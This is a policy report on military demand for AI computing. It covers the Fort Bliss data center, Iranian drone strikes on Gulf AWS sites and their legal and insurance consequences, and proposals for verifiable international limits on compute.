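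This argument justifies a particular data center only if the military needs much more computing power than it has, the site would supply it, and no other site could do so in time with less harm. The spy agencies' chip shortage supports the first condition. Support for the second is weak at Fort Bliss, where most of the capacity would go to commercial customers. If the Army used a tenth of the site, it would get 300 megawatts, enough for about 150,000 chips, and the military argument would justify only that tenth.

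Supporters could answer that commercial capacity is also useful in a war if the military can take it over quickly. This argument is stronger for sites with secure buildings and their own power than for data centers in general. It also does little to justify a site's location, which many people in El Paso are objecting to.

The risk to their bills depends on who builds the power plant. A 3-gigawatt gas plant would cost about $7.5 billion at the price used above. If El Paso Electric built it and the data center closed early, the utility might have to recover much of that from its 460,000 customers, at up to $16,000 each. If Carlyle built a separate plant for its own use, its investors would carry most of the risk. The Army has promised that the project will not affect residents' bills, but in April it had not decided who would build the plant.

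Water is a more local problem. Army documents rate the water risk in El Paso as "extremely high," and wells on the base draw on the Hueco Bolson aquifer, the city's main source. Officials promised that the data center would be "water neutral" but did not explain how it would replace the water it used. The November offer sets firmer conditions on water, but it also calls for large AI sites to use no more than 15 percent extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. These goals conflict in a hot desert because evaporating water is one of the cheapest ways to save electricity on cooling.

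The pollution would be large if the Army chose natural gas, which officials called the most likely option. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.37 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Generating 3 gigawatts all year this way would emit nearly 10 million tons, along with soot and other pollutants close to people's homes.

Voters elsewhere have sided strongly with the critics. In These Times reports that 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers, across ten states, won in the November 2026 elections. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire, and also found that the industry lost nearly all of them. These votes were mostly held where people were already fighting a project, so they don't represent the whole country. But a University of Pennsylvania poll in August found that about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, and opposition crosses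 party lines.

A county can refuse to rezone a farm for a data center, but it generally cannot apply its zoning rules to an Army base. Restrictions on private land might therefore make Army land more attractive to developers. A security program that offers this land can allow a data center to be built even if nearby residents still oppose it.

### Do security claims change what gets built?

So far, security claims have changed the legal options more than the number of data centers. The April findings had no projects attached when Trump signed them, and the Army's land deals were still conditional when it announced them. The emergency orders did keep open coal plants that would otherwise have closed, but the department justified the orders mainly by the risk of blackouts, which would have existed without military rivalry.

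Companies are also building data centers near El Paso that are not on military bases. Meta's will need 1 gigawatt, and Oracle and OpenAI plan to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells at Project Jupiter, just across the New Mexico border. Commercial demand was enough to attract more capacity to the area than the Army plans for Fort Bliss, which suggests that companies would build many of these sites without a security argument.

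The choice of energy sources also suggests that officials cite security to justify projects they already favor. In June 2022 President Biden used the same act to support transformers and other grid parts, along with clean-energy technologies. Trump's findings also cover grid equipment, but add coal and petroleum. Transformers have been scarce under both presidents, and the case for supporting them does not depend on politics. Supporting petroleum has very little to do with AI, since American power plants burn hardly any oil.

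According to the Federation of American Scientists, wind and solar will probably get no support under the April findings because the energy emergency declaration describes "intermittent" supply as a problem. The Army's November offer is more flexible. It accepts batteries, fuel cells and nuclear reactors, and it also accepts solar power if the developer combines it with a source that can run on demand. An administration concerned only with getting more computing power quickly would probably take the same approach.

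Slocum warns that the argument has no obvious limit. Every state has military bases, and most draw power from the public grid, so officials could describe almost any power plant as necessary to supply a base. The Justice Department's defense of the Mississippi data centers shows how officials can apply the same reasoning to commercial sites.

Local resistance may also have had some influence. Unlike the first offer, the November terms include a requirement that developers bring a power plant and an instruction to avoid aquifers, which address two of the main complaints in El Paso. But the Army had its own reasons to want power plants that could supply its bases, so the protests may have affected the water terms more than the power terms.

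### China has the power but not the chips

China has nearly the opposite problem. Its electricity use grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, enough to run more than 20 sites the size of the planned Fort Bliss data center all year. China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, while the United States added about 50. Most of the new Chinese capacity was wind and solar, which produce electricity only part of the time, but the gap is still very large.

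Cheap and plentiful power partly makes up for less efficient chips. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72. The Huawei system did about 1.7 times as much computing but used almost four times as much electricity. To match a 1-gigawatt American data center built with those Nvidia systems, China would need about 2.3 gigawatts and three times as many chips. It could find the extra electricity quite easily but would have trouble getting the extra chips.

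Military competition therefore leads to different decisions in the two countries. A Chinese official who gives the army more electricity takes little from civilian AI, because China runs short of chips before electricity. In the United States, both chips and electricity are short, and a military site that gets a turbine early can delay a civilian site. American officials also have more reason to use security powers to speed up power plants, since each month saved lets companies run chips they can already buy.

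For now, Cox's warning about China is weaker than it sounds, because rejecting one data center would not threaten the large American lead in AI computing capacity. Delays would matter more if Huawei greatly increased its output of good chips, because China could plug them in quickly while American companies were still waiting for transformers. That possibility is a good reason to expand the grid and the factories that supply it, which takes years, but a much weaker reason to rush the review of a single site beside a residential neighborhood.

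## What happens to investment when data centers become targets in war?

Military importance can speed up a data center's permits, but it can also give an enemy a reason to attack it. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

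### The strikes in the Gulf

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighters' water caused more damage. AWS normally protects customers by dividing each region into at least three "availability zones," separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. The zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). The attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual backup failed. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports.

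Some of the damage was permanent. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also argued the US military had used the data centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, it is highly likely that Iran struck the UAE sites on purpose, since its drones can easily hit something that large.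 The drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else.

Iran's claim that the three sites did military work is possible, but no public evidence shows that any of them did. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Amazon is one of four companies with a large Pentagon cloud contract. But Pentagon rules require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official approves an exception. If a military did use the Gulf sites, it more likely ran AI models there, close to the fighting, than stored secret files.

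### When may an army attack a data center?

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack a data center only if the site makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage." The contribution can be the site's present use or its intended future use. A Pentagon contract with the site's owner is not enough, because the site itself has to serve the military. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data center to find out what was inside.

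Suppose one building hosts a bank's accounts, a hospital's patient records and an army's targeting software. The software contributes to military action, and destroying it would hinder the army, though less if the army has a copy elsewhere. Under the dominant legal view, the whole building becomes a military objective, an expert told The Intercept (2026).

The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm.

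| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the bank's and hospital's servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Deaths among staff and neighbors | Count | Count |
| Deaths of patients whose doctors lose their records | Count if foreseeable | Count if foreseeable |
| Customers locked out of their bank accounts | Does not count unless physical harm follows | Does not count unless physical harm follows |

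If the army could switch to its copy in ten minutes and the hospital would be without records for days, a strike would probably be disproportionate under either view. If the army had no copy and losing the software would halt its air campaign for a week, the attacker would have a much stronger case. The attacker would also have to take feasible precautions, such as disabling the software with a cyberattack instead of a bomb.

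An attacker may not know that the hospital uses the data center, because outsiders can rarely find out who a data center's customers are. The law counts only foreseeable harm, so the attacker might not have to weigh the harm to patients at all.

Iran's strikes on the AWS sites were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to gain one. The public record is too thin for a final judgment on those strikes or on those by US and Israeli forces, which reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5.

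### The price of war insurance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Before the conflict, $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year. By early April it cost $5 million, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). The most cover a developer could buy for a single data center fell from $3 billion to about $100 million.

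The lower coverage limit matters more than the higher premium because it leaves whoever owns or finances a data center with nearly all the war risk. A 100-megawatt AI data center costs about $5 billion at the price used earlier, so the share its owner could insure against war fell from 60 percent to 2 percent. Insuring the whole site at the new rate would cost $250 million a year, or roughly a tenth of its revenue at full capacity, but no insurer was offering that much coverage.

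These prices date from the second month of the war and may have fallen since. A later review, Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, still describes lower coverage limits, tighter terms and higher rates. Even in peacetime, very large data centers can exceed the amounts insurers normally cover. *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* (Snape, 2026) discusses such projects, valued at more than $20 billion.

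Amazon could absorb its losses. It reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits for the outages (Caplan-Fisher, 2026, *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*), or about 0.3 percent of AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of rebuilding is not public and is probably much higher. A smaller company that had borrowed to build a single site in Bahrain might well have gone bankrupt.

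### Investment carried on

Gulf governments kept building data centers. In September, work continued on a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and its developer, Khazna, expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand. The Saudi company Humain was raising $2.5 billion and still planned more than 6 gigawatts. Official reassurances deserve some caution, since DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities played down damage from Iranian drones.

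American companies did not leave either. AWS is replacing its damaged equipment, and in September Amazon announced up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November. However, an adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that some international investors were carrying on almost as before while others were waiting to see what happens.

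OpenAI may be among those waiting. It had agreed to be the Abu Dhabi campus's first tenant but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (MSN, 2026). OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE. The strikes may have had little to do with the delay, since OpenAI had also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries.

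The strikes had no visible effect on Amazon's worldwide investment. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion in July and kept to that figure in October. AWS sales were growing at their fastest rate in nearly five years. Investors worried about how quickly Amazon was using up its cash rather than about the strikes.

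The war would have made the Gulf riskier for investors even without the drone strikes on data centers, and only some of the changes since March are clearly due to those strikes.

| Change | More likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data, and customers moving to other regions | Strikes on data centers | AWS told customers to leave the damaged regions |
| Higher war premiums | Wider war | Hotels and energy sites also paid more |
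| Lower insurance limit per data center | Unclear | No comparable figure for hotels or energy sites |
| Hesitant foreign investors | Both | Fighting resumed in the summer, and Iran named technology companies as targets |
| OpenAI's unsigned lease | Unclear | OpenAI also retreated elsewhere |

Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* reports that negotiators now look closely at force majeure clauses, which excuse a party that cannot perform because of events such as war. A builder who signs today will find it hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, so the contract has to state who pays if one happens.

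At the same time, Washington made it easier for some UAE companies to buy advanced AI chips, which encouraged investment. Gulf projects might have grown faster without the war, but nobody can say by how much.

### Stronger walls

AWS uses guards, fences and cameras to stop intruders. Walls and blast-proof panels would add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to Integrated Security Systems, which sells such panels and has an interest in making them look affordable. It is unclear how many Gulf owners have paid for these protections.

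At 6 percent of the cost of a $5 billion site, panels would cost $300 million, or $60 million a year over five years. They are worth paying for if they lower the yearly chance of losing the whole site by at least 1.2 percentage points. In a peaceful country, the chance is already far below that. In Bahrain, panels might achieve that reduction by protecting against drones that land nearby. But they would do much less against cruise missiles, which Iran said it fired at Amazon's Bahrain sites in July. Satellite images later showed damage to two of the sites. Stopping cruise missiles requires air defenses, which governments control.

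### One large site or ten small ones?

A large site is cheaper to run because all its chips share one grid connection, one cooling plant and one team of technicians. But sharing a grid connection also means that an attacker who destroys the main substation can stop every chip at once.

Suppose a company can build 1 gigawatt in one place for $50 billion or at ten scattered sites for $55 billion, and that each successful strike in a war destroys one site. Two strikes would cost the company $50 billion with one large site and $11 billion with ten small ones. Scattering would then save $39 billion in a war for an extra $5 billion in peacetime, so it pays if the chance of such a war over the sites' lifetime is above 13 percent. If the enemy can land eight strikes, scattering saves only $6 billion, and the chance would have to be above 83 percent. These costs are invented, but they show that scattering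 works best against an enemy with few accurate weapons, whereas Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbors on the first day of the war.

The example exaggerates the weakness of large sites, because a gigawatt campus has many buildings and one drone would rarely destroy them all. It also assumes the small sites are far apart. The UAE zones were separate enough to survive a fire or a local power cut, but they were all within range of the same attack. The customers who recovered best had copies of their data in another country.

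Distance between sites slows training much more than it slows running finished models, so it probably makes sense to train in large clusters far from any likely war and run models at smaller sites near their users. This would favor Texas over Abu Dhabi for the largest projects. But the Gulf offers cheap energy and willing investors, and so far these seem to have outweighed the risk of war.

### Would separate buildings protect civilians?

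International law requires governments to take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from attack. One obvious step is to keep military computing out of buildings that serve banks and hospitals. When North Korea attacked South Korea's defense-only data center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centers that can operate away from the company's commercial sites. Where full separation is impossible, Just Security suggests at least keeping military systems away from health and banking data.

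If the army in the earlier example moved its targeting software to its own building, the bank's and hospital's computers would no longer be in a lawful target, and destroying the army's building would not affect them.

Separation has drawbacks, mainly for unclassified military work that shares machines with commercial customers. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, say many technology companies may currently be unable to separate military from civilian work, especially when a government buys the same product as everyone else. Israel argues that it needs commercial clouds because its own data centers cannot match them. An army also has a less respectable reason to object, since a building used only by the military is easier for an enemy to identify.

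Keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings would probably not have saved the AWS sites. Separation does not deter an enemy that chooses targets because an American company owns them. Iran attacked the sites without any public evidence that they did military work, and its later explanations had little to do with what the computers were used for. It presented one claimed attack in Bahrain as punishment for assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. It called the July attack retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

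The proposal is more useful against an enemy that tries to follow the law, or that wants other countries to believe it does. Even then, the enemy must be able to tell which buildings are civilian. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites, but an enemy has little reason to believe the companies when the same chips can do civilian or military work.

Separation also conflicts with plans to use civilian data centers in an emergency. Carroll's proposed reserve would bring classified work into commercial buildings when war had made them worth attacking. Because intended future use can make a building a military objective, an enemy might argue that a data center promised to the Pentagon was a lawful target even before military work began there. That argument would be weak if the contract covered only a possible emergency, but stronger once war was certain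 and the Pentagon had given notice. Private insurers would cover little of the war damage, so cloud companies would have good reason to demand a government promise to cover their losses before they joined. Government-owned sites such as those planned for AI Arsenal would keep military work away from civilian customers, though data centers on Army land would put some of those customers' computing next to a military base.

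## Would international limits on military computing relieve the pressure?

Governments that fear each other's data centers could agree to limit them. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists, and none of the main diplomatic efforts on AI has one as a goal.

The most formal talks concern autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. At a conference in Geneva in November, 98 countries supported a binding treaty or were open to one, by a campaign group's count. But the conference needed consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterward whether to make it binding. The text will probably cover weapons but not computers. An army could use half its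 country's chips to find targets without using an autonomous weapon, as long as people decided what to attack.

Existing declarations on military AI are voluntary. The United States launched one in 2023 that asks governments to test their systems, review them for legality and keep the ability to switch them off. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement limits how much computing power a military may have.

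Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public and stay away from "bad actors." None of the four limits military use or amounts of compute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Persuading them to accept a limit on their own armed forces would be much harder.

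### Three kinds of limit

Researchers have gone further than diplomats by drafting international agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. Governments could use some of the same methods to calm a military rivalry, though neither draft is meant for that.

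| Limit | What inspectors must find out | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a country's total compute | How many chips it has, and where | Everything the chips do |
| Cap on large training runs | Whether chips are training a model, and how much computation that takes | The model's purpose |
| Ban on military use of declared civilian sites | Who is using the chips, and for what | Very little, without special technology |

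A cap on total compute is the simplest limit to check, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues' draft includes the register such a cap would need, though it does not propose the cap itself. Governments would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory and certify the destruction of old ones, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

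The main weakness of international limits is that countries could hide computing sites. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Reaching the banned level would take about two years on 16 H100s, which is why smaller clusters can go unregistered. But at the same efficiency, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours, so inspectors there would have to watch constantly or have records they could trust.

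The cap would also have to fall over time. By one cited estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the 10²⁴ limit with one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

Even a perfect cap on training would do little to limit military use. Armies could keep running existing models on as many chips as they liked, and could adapt them with extra training too small to need approval. The cap would mostly delay better models for both military and civilian users.

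### Checking a chip's work without seeing secrets

Of the three limits, a ban on military use of civilian sites most directly addresses the fear that a rival's commercial data centers are a reserve for its army. It is also the hardest to verify. Because the same chip can do civilian or military work, inspectors need to know something about the data, the model or the customer. A company would be reluctant to show a foreign government its models or its customers' medical records, and an army breaking the ban would be unlikely to reveal its war plans.

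The fullest study of this problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, several of whom work at RAND. They divide verification into four tasks:

- Check that declared work really took place as declared.
- Check that the declared work follows the rules.
- Check that declared clusters did no other work.
- Check that there are no hidden clusters.

A government can cheat by getting past any one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest of them. A cap on total compute depends almost entirely on finding hidden clusters, but a ban on military use depends on all four checks.

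Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices: taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

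Inspections might protect secrets by using Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. The data center's owner and the inspectors first agree on a test program. The owner supplies encrypted records of the work, and the inspectors supply encrypted test questions. The chip runs the program without revealing either side's material to the other, then issues a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail." Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic to test an AI model for safety.

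A ban on military use would still need a test to identify that use. A program could search for missile coordinates or weapons data, and Baker and colleagues suggest data limits of this kind as a way to restrict military models. But a journalist and a spy could submit identical requests to translate a phone call from Tehran, and an intelligence agency could open an account through an ordinary-looking company. Governments would also have to agree on whether running an army's payroll counts as military use.

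Small amounts of military work could escape the sensors too. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can estimate its computing from its electricity use to within 2 percent. The owner could then hide the work of 2,000 chips. That may be enough, since Maven needed little computing even at its busiest in the Iran war. Baker and colleagues study only computing jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, and a short burst of targeting work could fall well below that scale.

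Whistleblowers can report violations now, without new technology. They are more promising for detecting a large training project, which employs many engineers, than secret use of a finished model. Few people may know about such use, and those who do may have security clearances and face prison if they talk. China is also likely to treat whistleblowers more harshly than the United States does, so whistleblowing might expose American violations more often than Chinese ones.

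None of the technical layers was ready when Baker and colleagues published their study in July 2025. They expected that governments could get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers had made substantial progress. Four months later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chip features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months.

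A narrower promise would be easier to verify. For example, a company could show that one cluster spent March training a weather model, without having to prove anything about its other clusters. This would not rule out military use elsewhere, but it might reassure a rival that was especially worried about that site.

### What nuclear inspectors can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. If a government takes material out of a civilian plant, the agency's inspectors aim to detect it early enough for other governments to respond before the material becomes a bomb. The inspectors cannot physically stop the removal.

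How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly someone could use it in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that making metal parts for a bomb would take three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations, but only seven to ten days from plutonium metal. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a year for low-enriched uranium and within a month for separated plutonium. A government that started with plutonium metal might therefore finish the parts before inspectors noticed anything missing.

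The same arithmetic applies to data centers. Suppose a government starts converting a civilian site to military work the day after an inspection, and inspectors recognize the conversion on their next visit. The table shows how much warning they would get in this worst case.

| Conversion takes | Monthly inspection | Weekly inspection | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months' warning | Almost 6 months' warning | 6 months' warning |
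| 1 month | No warning | About 3 weeks' warning | 1 month's warning |
| 1 day | 29 days too late | 6 days too late | 1 day's warning |

If converting a civilian site to military use takes months, as it probably does for classified work in the United States, monthly visits are enough, because inspectors would see workers laying separate cables or building a sealed room. If an official can convert a site in a day by changing the priority of jobs, as might eventually be possible on China's planned national network, only continuous monitoring gives any warning. Even then, a day's warning may be too short to be useful unless the rival can convert its own sites just as fast.

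Military use of computing also leaves less evidence than the removal of uranium. If a government removes 100 kilograms of uranium, inspectors who arrive three weeks late can still find that it is missing. Chips used to plan air strikes during those three weeks can be back in use at a bank, looking the same as before. Inspectors would need tamper-proof records of the chips' past work, which depend on the unfinished technology that Baker and colleagues describe.

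The nuclear record is also mixed. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. A limit on computing power could work even if a few small countries stayed out, because they have few advanced chips, but it would need both the United States and China.

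### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes another way to restrain rivals, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could sabotage the project. The rival might start by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data center as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate.

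The idea needs no treaty or inspectors, which makes it attractive when governments distrust each other. Spies already watch large AI projects, and big data centers depend on exposed equipment such as electrical transformers.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The saboteur also has to judge when a project has become too dangerous. A training run for a commercial chatbot may look much like a bid for domination, so a nervous government could attack the wrong project. If it waited too long, the developer might already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

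For civilian investors, this kind of deterrence could be worse than the rivalry it is meant to control. It works only if large data centers remain vulnerable, and insurers in the Gulf have already responded to that kind of vulnerability. Owners would want to harden or scatter their sites, which costs money and weakens the threat. The strategy also targets projects that could upset the balance of power, so it would do little to stop an army from quietly renting existing models.

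A treaty might still need a threat to enforce it. Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed, and members could use the proposed register to find the chips. The United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear bases, as Baker and colleagues point out, but those were military sites. After the attacks on AWS, a company might be less willing to have its newest building listed.

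### The case against limits

The most obvious objection is that a government could cheat. If inspectors reliably find sites with 10,000 chips, the government could hide 100,000 chips in 20 sites of 5,000. The scattered sites would still be good at running models, which is what an army in a war would mostly need.

However, every extra site increases the chance of getting caught. If each had a 10 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. A government with a smaller plan could hide it more easily but would gain less. Limits can therefore be useful even if inspectors miss some cheating, provided that what they miss is too small to change the outcome of a war. This condition is easier to meet for limits on total compute than for limits on military use of civilian sites, where even a small violation might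 matter.

Another objection is that civilian growth would be lost. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above its training limit by mid-2025, so companies could not train another model on the scale of today's leading ones. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, that medical technology and self-driving cars could get exemptions, and that companies would still own their data centers. These concessions protect today's services but not the expectation of better ones, which is much of what investors are paying for.

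Their main reply is that the alternative could be human extinction. A government that shares this fear may accept very large sacrifices, but one that worries only about falling behind a rival's army has much less reason to, especially while military AI still needs so little of the total computing power.

Limits may also favor whichever country is behind. The United States now has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. An equal ceiling of 20 percent would make the United States give up nearly three-quarters of its capacity, while China could still grow by a third. If both countries instead froze at their present levels, China would accept a permanent disadvantage of five to one.

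The naval powers faced this problem in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty limited American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, and the countries scrapped dozens of large ships. The treaty slowed a costly race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and Japan left the system in 1936. An unequal limit on chips might also last for a while if China valued the savings and predictability more than the chance to catch up. That seems unlikely now, because China's chip output is still low and its leaders are determined to raise it.

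American officials could argue that a lead is worthless if the rival soon closes it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against a one-sided pause, but a weaker one for giving up the lead in chips, which lasts longer than a lead in models.

### Would a cap free computing power for civilians?

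Whether international limits would relieve the pressure depends on what they cover. If the United States and China limited only their military computing, the spare chips could go to civilians, but there would not be many because the American military still uses so little computing. A limit agreed before Congress funded AI Arsenal could prevent more displacement, though the program is also small next to private spending.

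A cap on a country's total compute would directly restrict civilian investment, and it could also worsen competition with the military. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and the military uses 10 and civilians the other 90. If the military wants another 10, civilians have to give them up. Without a cap, chipmakers could eventually supply both. The treaty would make a temporary shortage permanent, and each government would have to decide every year how much of the fixed supply to give its military.

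Investment would shrink to little more than replacement. If chips last five years, owners would replace about a fifth of their capacity each year, and they would need fewer chips each time as chips improved. Suppliers of power plants and transformers would also lose much of their new business. Some nearby residents might welcome the slowdown, but such a limit would be a poor way to protect the AI industry from military pressure. More generally, Hickey calls regulation of computing resources "a coarse tool" that often reduces civilian and military capacity together.

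A training cap would have a more mixed effect. Companies would no longer need their largest clusters for new models, so they could use those chips to serve customers, and prices might fall for a year or two. After that, companies would probably have less reason to add computing capacity, because they would be training fewer new models.

A ban on military use of civilian data centers would leave the most room for civilian growth. If both governments trusted the ban, they would no longer see a new data center in Texas or Gansu as a military reserve. But governments that could no longer count on using civilian chips in a war might buy more chips for military sites, so the ban would also need a cap on those sites.

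Better verification could help civilian companies even without a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly because it cannot tell what foreign buyers will do with them, and the restrictions affect harmless uses along with military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on exported chips could allow more sales without giving up the security goals. A Chinese hospital might then buy Nvidia chips, but only if American officials believed the checks could detect secret military use.

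Governments could also limit the weapons that computing power supports. Hickey proposes this because outsiders can recognize military hardware far more easily than the purpose of a chip. If AI mainly makes missiles and aircraft more effective, a country with fewer of them gains less from extra computing. Inspectors would also not have to enter civilian data centers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Cheap drones would be harder to count than those missiles, and civilian factories can make them in large numbers.
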